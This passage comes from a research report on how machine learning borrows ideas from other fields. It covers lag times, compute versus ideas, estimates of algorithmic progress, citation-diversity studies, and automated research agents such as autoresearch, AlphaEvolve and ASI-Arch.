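The median lag is 32 years, with a range of 9 to 65, and the median for the five strict imports is 23 years. For the eight cases with an estimate in the last column, the median avoidable wait is about 4 years, compared with a median full lag of about 30. For most of the lag, a researcher who had read everything could have done little with the idea, because some other part of machine learning that it needed was not yet available.

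This lowers the estimate from the earlier example, in which other fields supplied one usable idea every two years and each waited thirty years. If only four of those years were avoidable, about two ideas would be ready for use at any time instead of fifteen. The real number could be higher, because the table leaves out ideas that machine learning hasn't adopted, such as one from 1990 that nobody has yet recognised.

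Computing power was the most direct cause of the end of only one of the thirteen waits, the one for pipelining, which became necessary once chips were fast enough to make very large models worthwhile. Data did not clearly end any of them. Both would matter more under a stricter definition of effective use. For example, convolutional networks read digits in 1989 but took over image recognition only in 2012, with the help of graphics chips and the ImageNet collection. Counting to 2012 would extend their lag from 27 years to 50.

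### Whether ideas or computing power were scarce

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument for the importance of computing power. Sutton reads 70 years of AI research as showing that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in what they know about chess or speech. That helps for a while, until a simpler method with far more computation overtakes theirs.

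Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can win out over a better one because it suits the hardware and software of its time. The Transformer plausibly benefited in this way. During training it processes all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips, while an LSTM has to go through them in order. A comparison that counts operations leaves out this advantage, so 352× may understate how much the Transformer helped in practice.

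The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that human ingenuity had not gone away, citing convolutional networks, which people had designed by hand to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. The scaling results give Brooks some support. More computation makes LSTMs better, but they fall further behind Transformers with every increase, so somebody had to think of a better design. Ideas and compute can still partly replace each other. The compute used for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold increase would take roughly four years.

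Growing compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. At small scale, the same idea might look like a minor improvement that better tuning could match. Epoch AI says that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. But it also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

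So neither input was scarce by itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that expresses this directly:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much labour gives 3.5 times the progress if compute stays the same, and ten times the progress if compute also grows tenfold. An automated laboratory that could read every physics journal would therefore still need compute to find the few ideas worth keeping.

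Sutton's lesson may also help predict which imported ideas last. Dynamic programming, trial and error, and diffusion are general procedures that can use more computation. Rosenblatt's random wiring copied a particular detail of the retina, and later networks dropped it.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over seven years with the 11-fold gain that hardware would have made at the original rate of Moore's law.

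For language models, the newer estimates disagree widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. (The first author is Anson Ho, who did not work on the 2020 diffusion paper.) Within three families of Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. After allowing for compute, leading models improved by 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

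e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because the three families give very different values for the effect of compute. Ho's team also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a high estimate of algorithmic progress, based on the most efficient model to reach each level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate, holding data and model size fixed.

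| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh | Small models and their data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Algorithms at fixed data and model size | About 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly from pretraining | 6× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The baseline also matters. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the choice of baseline to distort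 AI companies' own figures only slightly, since they probably compare each model with one from a few months before. Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that algorithms have improved quickly. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If so, outside studies that relied on those estimates credited compute with too much of Claude's improvement and underestimated the contribution of algorithms. His co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point the same day, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

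Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the preceding years. Gundlach and colleagues' accounting ends in 2023 and Barnett's list ends in 2024, so neither covers the newest gains. Outsiders cannot estimate how much of those gains came from imported ideas until the companies publish the methods behind them.

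## Checking the count against citations and paper texts

In the hand count, 4 of 36 components of today's language models came from outside machine learning, all of them from other parts of computing. A list of 36 could be unrepresentative. Other researchers have measured borrowing across tens of thousands of papers, either by collecting authors' descriptions of their ideas or by counting which fields the papers cite. One disputed classification hardly affects the results in datasets this large, but neither method identifies the major advances.

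### Borrowing that authors announce

Sternlicht and Hope built their CHIMERA collection partly to train models that suggest new combinations of ideas. It contains 28,164 cases, which they call recombinations, from the abstracts of AI papers published between 2019 and 2024. A recombination can be a blend, which merges two or more ideas or methods into one approach, or an inspiration, in which an idea from one area suggests a solution in another. In one inspiration, roboticists had robots explore unknown terrain the way dogs herd sheep.

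| Type | Cases | Between disciplines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirations | 9,578 | 5,182 | 54.1% |
| Blends | 18,586 | 1,792 | 9.6% |
| Total | 28,164 | 6,974 | 24.8% |

The overall share depends heavily on the proportion of inspirations in the collection. They make up about a third of it, and if they made up half, the overall share would be 32%.

To build the collection, annotators marked up 580 abstracts that contained words such as "combine" or "inspired". Sternlicht and Hope used 364 of these to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model, to detect recombinations in abstracts and to identify each one's type and the ideas it joins. They then ran the model on abstracts from nine AI-related subject categories, without filtering by keyword. GPT-4o assigned each idea to a discipline.

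They estimate that 80.55% of the extracted cases are accurate. This figure comes from a third model, GPT-4.1, which checked 2,000 of them. It approved a case if both ideas were meaningful scientific concepts and the abstract really described the stated relation between them. On 100 test cases its judgments closely matched those of a doctoral student, with a score of 0.912 out of 1. (The appendix puts the number of approved cases at 799, but 80.55% of 2,000 is 1,611, so one of the figures must be a mistake.)

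The accuracy estimate covers only the cases that the model extracted. On the test abstracts, the model recovered about 37% of what the annotators had marked, compared with 57% for a second person. One case it missed was a method for training language models on human preferences. The method is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. It appears to make real use of an idea from psychology, but the abstract describes the connection indirectly and the model returned nothing.

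None of the percentages is a share of all AI papers. Even among the 580 abstracts selected by keyword, 311 described no recombination. The collection leaves out borrowed ideas that the abstract doesn't mention and includes borrowed ideas that led nowhere. Some blends between disciplines are just applications. For example, one paper combines deep learning with archaeological knowledge to date ancient bronzes, which may help archaeologists but gives machine learning no new method.

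CHIMERA treats computer science as a single discipline, so all four imports in the hand count would be internal by its definition. Its cross-field shares are still much higher than the hand count's, even for blends, which match working imports more closely.

Part of the explanation is that authors often credit fields that rarely supply a mechanism. Among the most frequent pairings in CHIMERA, 915 inspirations come from cognitive science and 216 from the study of neurons and cognition. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics closest to the origins of diffusion models, accounts for only 25 of the collection's 43,393 distinct ideas. CHIMERA also covers robotics and computer vision, which may borrow more than language models do. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check which of the 6,974 cross-disciplinary cases other developers adopted.

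### Citation diversity in language research

Citations also reveal sources that authors leave out of their abstracts. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined about 77,000 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They sorted the papers' 3.1 million citations into 23 broad fields and measured their diversity with the index

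diversity = 1 − Σ p_f²

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. If a paper makes eight citations to computer science, one to linguistics and one to mathematics, its diversity is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. If the split is five, three and two, the diversity is 0.62. The index is the probability that two citations drawn at random (putting the first one back) belong to different fields.

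Wahle and colleagues report in their abstract that NLP's citation diversity fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In their detailed results, however, 0.31 is the diversity of incoming citations, which reflects who uses NLP's ideas. The diversity of outgoing citations, a better guide to the ideas NLP imports, fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

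The direction of this trend is more reliable than the exact values. Wahle and colleagues report an overall outgoing diversity of 0.57, but they also report that 81.8% of NLP's outgoing citations go to computer science. With one share that large, the diversity formula cannot give more than 0.33.

Computer science received about 54% of NLP's citations in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Linguistics' share of the citations outside computer science fell from 60% in 2000 to 27% in 2020, and mathematics gained much of that lost share. The proportion of NLP's citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020.

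This is less alarming than it sounds, because a small, young field has little work of its own to cite. NLP had been unusually open to other fields, and by 2022 it cited itself about as much as the average field did.

Citation diversity is also a poor measure of imported ideas. Suppose a paper takes its central mechanism from one biology article, and its other 39 references are to computer science. Its diversity is only 0.05. Another paper applies a standard language model to hospital records and cites 30 computer science papers and ten medical ones. Its diversity is 0.38, although it brings no outside method into machine learning.

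### Where machine learning's citations go

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five branches of AI using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They measured the diversity of cited disciplines with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each discipline's share of citations. Entropy is zero when all citations go to one discipline and rises as they spread across more. Machine learning drew on the widest range of disciplines, with an average entropy of about 1.9, compared with about 1.5 for the other branches. If the logarithm is natural, these averages are equivalent to citing about 6.7 and 4.5 disciplines equally.

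About 30% of machine learning's citations went to statistical disciplines and 20% to engineering, including control and electrical engineering. These are probably shares of its citations to fields outside AI, since they come from a diagram of citation flows between AI's branches and outside fields.

Li and colleagues' statistical group combines ordinary statistics with "Statistical and Nonlinear Physics". The strict rule treats these two differently, so the 30% figure cannot be used to check the strict count. The labels also look unreliable, because the same classification assigns more than 80% of the sources for web search research to computational mechanics, which simulates how solids and fluids behave under force. Search engine researchers are very unlikely to rely on that subject so heavily.

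If the broad pattern is right, machine learning mostly cites neighbouring fields, which agrees with the hand count, where imports from physics, biology and psychology are rare in language models. But the hand count includes no imports from statistics either. Many of the citations to neighbouring fields are probably for tools that machine learning adopted long ago, which are treated as internal under the one-step rule.

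### Whether the field has become more closed

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that AI's reliance on outside disciplines has grown, but their entropy measure doesn't show this. They describe the diversity of sources as largely unchanged over time in all five branches.

A newer dataset shows strong boundaries within AI. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) linked 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in language processing, machine learning and computer vision. They divided the number of links between two communities by the number expected if authors chose papers at random. For example, if a third of all papers were about vision and two thirds of vision researchers' citations were to one another's papers, the ratio would be 2.

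Most of the links in this dataset come from similarities between texts, so the team repeated the analysis with 138,049 real citations. From 2022 to 2024, each community cited itself 2.0 to 2.3 times as often as expected, while machine learning papers cited language papers at 0.38 times the expected rate. The communities were already separated in the earlier periods. The dataset leaves out everything beyond these three communities, so a machine learning paper's citations to physics, for example, would not affect the result.

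Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 conference papers from 1998 to 2022 and found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. Industry-funded papers also cited more recent work than unfunded papers did, which could matter for imported ideas because those traced earlier had a median lag of 32 years. Hazra, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, found that computer scientists tend to cite recent work from their own field but older work from mathematics and physics. A researcher who reads only recent papers would miss much of that older work.

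Hazra and colleagues also found that computer science papers posted online between 2005 and 2009 cited physics more than mathematics, and that this later reversed. But their sample for those years has only 648 papers, and much of the physics cited across all the years studied was quantum physics, which probably reflects work on quantum computing.

These datasets suggest that language research drew on a narrower range of sources as it grew, while machine learning's range changed little up to 2024. None of them covers 2025 or 2026, when AI took over much more of the research at leading companies.

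### Whether distant ideas matter more when they arrive

Rare imports could still be important if they produced unusually large advances. Brian Uzzi and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), using 17.9 million papers from all sciences. For every pair of journals in each paper's reference list, they compared how often the two were cited together against how often they would be if citations were shuffled at random. They used the typical pair to measure how conventional a paper was overall, and the most unusual tenth of pairs to measure whether it also contained something novel. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited.

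| | Highly conventional overall | Less conventional overall |
|---|---|---|
| Contains unusual pairs | 9.1% became hits | 5.3% became hits |
| No unusual pairs | 5.8% became hits | 2.1% became hits |

Papers that added a few unusual sources to a mostly conventional base had the best odds of becoming hits. Speculative decoding, which took a single mechanism from processor design, fits this description. But even in the group with the best odds, more than 90% of papers did not become hits. Uzzi's team also used a database that consisted mainly of journals, while machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences.

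Wahle and colleagues found that before 2000, highly cited NLP papers generally drew on a wider range of fields than other papers did, but in the 2010s they drew on a narrower range. The largest successes of that decade came from neural networks, and researchers could build on them while citing mainly one another.

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023), Feng Shi and James Evans analysed tens of millions of biomedical papers, physics papers and patents. They trained a model to predict which keywords and which cited journals would appear together, and counted a paper as surprising when the model gave its combination a low probability. Surprising work was more likely to be among the 10% most cited. It came most often from researchers in one field publishing a solution for readers in a distant field, and less often from teams with mixed backgrounds.

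The physicist John Hopfield, who developed a model of memory, is a good example of an outsider to machine learning. But the Transformer, the largest measured advance in language models, came from people already working on language. So even if ideas from distant fields are highly cited, they may not supply most of the technical progress.

Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili (2015) found direct evidence for the importance of nearby ideas. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, they examined about 2,800 American patents on fullerenes and nanotubes, which are tiny carbon structures. They used software to group the patents' abstracts into topics and identified the patents that started new topics. These patents tended to draw on a narrow range of earlier technology. Patents that combined a broader range were more valuable economically but less likely to start a new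 topic. Kaplan and Vakili argue that deep knowledge of one area helps inventors notice when something doesn't fit.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different kinds of success. A patent can start a new line of work without earning much, and a paper can collect citations by making an existing idea useful to a new audience. All the studies are observational, so better researchers may also simply be more willing to look outside their own fields.

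In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied scientists at work rather than their publications, spending a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their meetings. *How Scientists Think* (1997) reports 99 analogies from 16 meetings, only two of which came from outside biology. When scientists worked on a problem, they usually compared it with a similar experiment or a related organism. They used distant analogies mainly to explain an idea to others, much as dropout's inventors used their comparison with conspiracies.

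Dunbar's observations show how scientists normally reason, but 16 meetings are too few to catch rare events. A similar study of machine learning laboratories in the 1980s would probably have missed the moment Watkins came across dynamic programming.

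## Testing research agents that optimise a fixed score

The citation studies describe research by people. In a narrow pipeline, a program, now usually a language model, repeatedly changes some code, trains an AI model with it, and keeps the change only if a fixed score improves. The pipeline keeps an idea from another field only if the program proposes it and the early tests go well.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

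In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, let an AI agent run such a loop for two days on a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The changes also worked on a model with 24 layers instead of 12. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*.

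gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) describes four of the larger changes. The agent added a missing multiplier that made attention focus more sharply, and it regularised a set of parameters that Karpathy had left unregularised. It also let attention reach further back in the text, and corrected the settings that control how long AdamW remembers past gradients. By this report's coding, all four were already known in machine learning and none is an import. They mostly fixed things Karpathy had overlooked.

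Critics said that Karpathy had reinvented part of AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its earlier experiments and can use the internet, which the older searches could not do. He is right about what the agent could do, but in this run it mostly tuned settings. He later told it to look for ideas in a public contest for training small models. It then added two structural changes that helped, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. The agent did borrow ideas once Karpathy told it where to look, but they came from another machine learning project.

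### The nanoGPT speedrun

In that contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Techniques applied directly from a paper or library made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and ideas invented during the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the directly applied techniques accounted for 55% of the progress.

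METR calls that first group "imported", but it includes anything from a machine learning paper, so the figure is not a share of imports as this report defines them. METR also counts the optimiser Muon as invented, while this report counts it as a working import from numerical linear algebra.

AI agents shared credit for four of the records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and none as invented, but it warns that recent human records look much the same.

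In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran larger tests on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Two agents ran about 10,000 experiments, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents' recipes relied heavily on methods that people had recently posted. In one round that required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

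One possible explanation was that the agents paid too much attention to other people's entries. Prime Intellect therefore cut off internet access and ran 18 models 153 times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Yet no run produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found the same winning ideas.

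The speedrun's maintainer had a similar impression of an earlier METR test. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, he thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same kind of loop to almost any program that a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then rewrite programs from a database, and the best correct versions are added to the database.

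AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, with additions such as random noise and new loss terms. Here techniques from machine learning helped solve a problem in mathematics, so ideas moved out of machine learning rather than into it.

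*Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve has no library of scientific papers and that only the text in the prompt guides its search. Its ideas must therefore come from the language models' training or from the user's instructions. Some successors add a library. GeoEvolve looks up geographic knowledge in each round, but for a geography problem this knowledge comes from within the field. In the system described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), agents search the literature before proposing anything, so they could find ideas from other fields.

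### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch is the only one of these systems whose developers measured where its ideas came from. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had it design models with linear attention, a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. It started from an existing design called DeltaNet and ran 1,773 experiments. Its best design raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a strong human design.

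A language model then labelled the origin of each component:

| Designs | Human literature | The system's own analysis | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| Best 105 | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |

The "human literature" was a library of about 100 papers on linear attention, so it gave ASI-Arch almost no access to ideas from other fields. ASI-Arch did propose some mechanisms inspired by physics, but the best designs rarely used them. Xu and colleagues compare this to good scientific practice, in which researchers build on proven techniques. The pattern may also reflect the test, which gave each design one short training run at 20 million parameters. The percentages are rough because a language model did the labelling.

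Two of ASI-Arch's safeguards could also reject a real breakthrough. The system stops any run that trains more than twice as slowly as DeltaNet. It discards any design whose loss is more than 10% lower than DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the model has seen the answers. That assumption is usually right, but a real advance could produce the same drop in loss.

Its successor, described in *ASI-Evolve* (2026), again started from about 100 papers on efficient language models when it designed new attention layers.

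### Searches without a language model

Some older systems had no access to research literature. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, began with empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations. It changed programs at random and favoured those that learned best. The search found a small neural network trained by backpropagation, and later techniques such as averaging a model's weights. When training data were scarce, it found a technique similar to dropout.

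AutoML-Zero found these methods without any information about control theory or the evolution of sex, so a blind search can sometimes replace borrowing ideas from other fields. But the tasks were tiny, and researchers already knew all the methods it found.

In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind let many agents play games while an outer program adjusted the rule by which the agents learned. The rule it found using 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games, including the ones designed by people. It also did well on games that were not used in the search.

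Oh and colleagues analysed the rule and found signs that it uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, an idea Sutton had reached through animal psychology. But the team had already built in actions, rewards and learned predictions, so the search began with much of what reinforcement learning took from other fields.

### Choosing experiments

A research agent that chooses its experiments well can try more unusual ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. The benchmark compares the model with the best human expert attempt on each task, using 24 experts in total and at least two per task.

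The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model sort 540 final submissions by novelty. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published parts, and some changed a part's structure, but none contained an invented part. The human experts didn't invent any parts either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published parts, and 8% changed a part's structure. Invention may not have been worth the risk with 40 chip-hours and a clear target.

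These categories don't measure whether an idea came from another field, because a method taken from a physics journal is already in the literature and so would not count as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn's more relevant observation is that the strongest submissions made no "non-obvious cross-domain adaptation".

On four tasks they also hid the scoring function, and the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Researchers who look for ideas in another field usually have no scoring function at all.

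### Carrying lessons between tasks

Importing an idea from another field means applying a lesson from one problem to a very different one. In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues tested a much easier version of this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five AI agents series of related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, and usually allowed 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, while another started afresh every time.

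Experience helped the agents get good results sooner but seldom improved their final results. The experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6's final results improved substantially, by 7.6 points.

In a smaller test, some agents received notes from related problems and others from unrelated ones. The relevant notes did not reliably improve final results, and very specific notes kept one agent working with a weaker type of model. Qin and colleagues conclude that keeping knowledge and using it well are separate abilities. Each series had only three to five problems, so longer experience might help more. Still, if agents have trouble reusing lessons from closely related problems, knowing a lot of physics may not be enough for them to apply it to machine learning.

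### Why a fixed score works against imports

Even when a model proposes an outside idea, it tends to score too low to be kept, because the old method has usually had years of tuning and the new one has had none. Prime Intellect's agents had this problem in May 2026 when they tested an optimiser called SOAP. Prime Intellect reports that the agents did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new optimiser, and that they may have dropped SOAP too early. The agents later set their best results with recipes that included SOAP.

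An idea imported from another field may also need several changes to a model at once. Suppose one change makes the model 2% worse, another makes it 1% worse, and the two together make it 6% better. A loop that tests the changes one at a time and keeps only improvements rejects both.

The argument from scale is weaker than it first appears, because a small test would have been enough to notice the Transformer's advantage. According to the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the Transformer was already about seven times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^16 operations, which a modern chip can perform in under a minute. Some ideas do help only in large models, and training models to reason is probably one of them.

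Whether an automated pipeline kept Song and Ermon's 2019 model, an early result in diffusion, would have depended on which common score it used. The model had a worse FID, a standard measure of image quality, than an established GAN (25.32 against 21.7, where lower is better), so a pipeline that used FID would have discarded it. But on the inception score, another standard measure, it set a record among models trained without labels, so a pipeline that used that score would have kept it.

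The 2020 experiments by Ho and colleagues fit the second argument almost perfectly. They tried two changes to the original training method and got these FID scores:

| | Original weights in the loss | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts a slightly cleaner image | 13.22 | Training was unstable |
| Network predicts the noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

Each change alone made the model worse, but together they made it competitive with GANs. A loop that tested one change at a time and kept only those that improved the score could not have got from 13.22 to 3.17, although trying all four combinations would have found the pair that worked.

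Short tests would also have been a problem, because a four-minute test on one chip would have used less than 0.1% of the 85 chip-hours the finished model needed.

### Long shots and diverse populations

The best reply is that automated experiments are cheap, so a laboratory can afford many failures. Suppose one outside idea in 200 is useful and a single test is enough to recognise it. Then 700 experiments have a 97% chance of finding at least one:

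1 − (199/200)^700 ≈ 0.97

If each idea needs 50 experiments of tuning before anyone can judge it, 700 experiments cover only 14 ideas and the chance falls to 7%. Ten times as many experiments would raise it to 50%. More computing power therefore helps, as long as the system uses it to try ideas that are unlikely to work instead of doing further tuning.

Better models also follow the loop less rigidly. In the August tests, Prime Intellect saw Fable 5 run out of single changes that helped and begin testing pairs of changes that hurt the score separately but improved it together. The strongest models also returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed, which is the kind of persistence that diffusion needed.

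Fixed scores can also reward more than tuning. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's agents proposed their own ideas and outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

Some systems deliberately keep a diverse population of programs, because a search that always modified the best one would soon stop making progress. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, sorts programs into a grid by length and by how much their text differs from the others. A new program can enter an empty cell whatever its score, but it can enter an occupied cell only by outscoring the program already there. The system also divides its programs into separate "islands" that only occasionally exchange their best members. In an experiment in *CodeEvolve* (2025), a system of this type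 surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only when it used such a grid.

A grid like this would give an early diffusion model a better chance than Karpathy's loop would. But it protects unusual code, whether or not the idea behind the code is unusual. A needlessly long version of an old method might get its own cell, while a short program based on thermodynamics might have to compete with a well-tuned program in the same cell.

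### A checklist for judging a pipeline

These questions help to judge whether a pipeline could have found a particular import. The answers for the three systems are this report's own.

| Question | Autoresearch | AlphaEvolve | ASI-Arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything direct it to other fields? | No, unless the user does | No, unless the user does | No, its library covers linear attention |
| Can it change every part that the idea affects? | Only the training code | Only the code that the user opens to it | Only the model's design |
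| Can it make several changes in one test? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a weak first version survive? | No, though the agent may try it again | Possibly, if it differs enough from the others | Only if it ranks among the best 50 |
| Is the first test long enough? | Only for ideas that help within minutes | Depends on the user's test | Only for ideas that help very small models |
| Would the score show the gain? | Only if the loss falls | Depends on the user's score | Yes, unless the loss falls by more than 10% |

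## Testing whether AI systems connect distant fields

The research agents described above seldom had a reason to look outside machine learning. A general-purpose model working on an open question is freer to draw on other fields covered in its training data. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice two causes of the same symptom and see a possible cure. The post's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them. By February 2025 that seemed less clear.

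The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggests two explanations. A model's parameters stop changing after training, so it cannot learn from its own thoughts. It also works only on what the user asks, while a person's mind wanders and occasionally connects things that person hasn't thought about for years. Gwern proposes a background loop to imitate this:

1. Draw two random concepts from a store.
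2. Ask a model for a non-obvious link between them.
3. Ask a second model to score the link for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best links to the store, so that later draws can build on them.

The loop works only if good ideas are easier to recognise than to invent. Nearly all the pairs would be useless, and Gwern guesses that the search could cost up to 20 times as much as the model's ordinary work. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, though a research laboratory might.

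The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says most of his own contributions came from applying knowledge from one field to another. Someone who knows N fields can look for links between N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 fields and 4,950 for 100. Hanson thinks universities neglect this work, partly because experts resist corrections from outsiders, so a lot remains to be found. He suggests having models compare knowledge from two distant fields, look for contradictions, resolve them, and repeat.

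The list of pairs is much shorter for machine learning because one side is fixed: with 100 fields, only 99 pairs include it. The same is true of single ideas. The CHIMERA collection of combined ideas contains 43,393 distinct ideas, which make about 940 million pairs, but a researcher with one problem to solve has to consider each idea only once. A language model could comment on all of them with fairly little compute, but it is harder to work out which comments are worth testing in an experiment.

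### Ideas that stay close to the starting papers

The largest test so far suggests that AI models' ideas stay close to their starting point even when the models are asked for something novel. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. Each run began with five related papers. Four of the five agent designs could also search a large database of scientific literature. All five had instructions to be novel, and one prompt asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

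Tang and Yang compared the ideas by converting each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the cosine distance between vectors. This distance is zero when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the ideas become less alike.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (average distance between ideas in the same area) | 0.554 | 0.599 |
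| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were less varied than human papers in 11 of the 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception. They were also closer to their starting papers in all 12.

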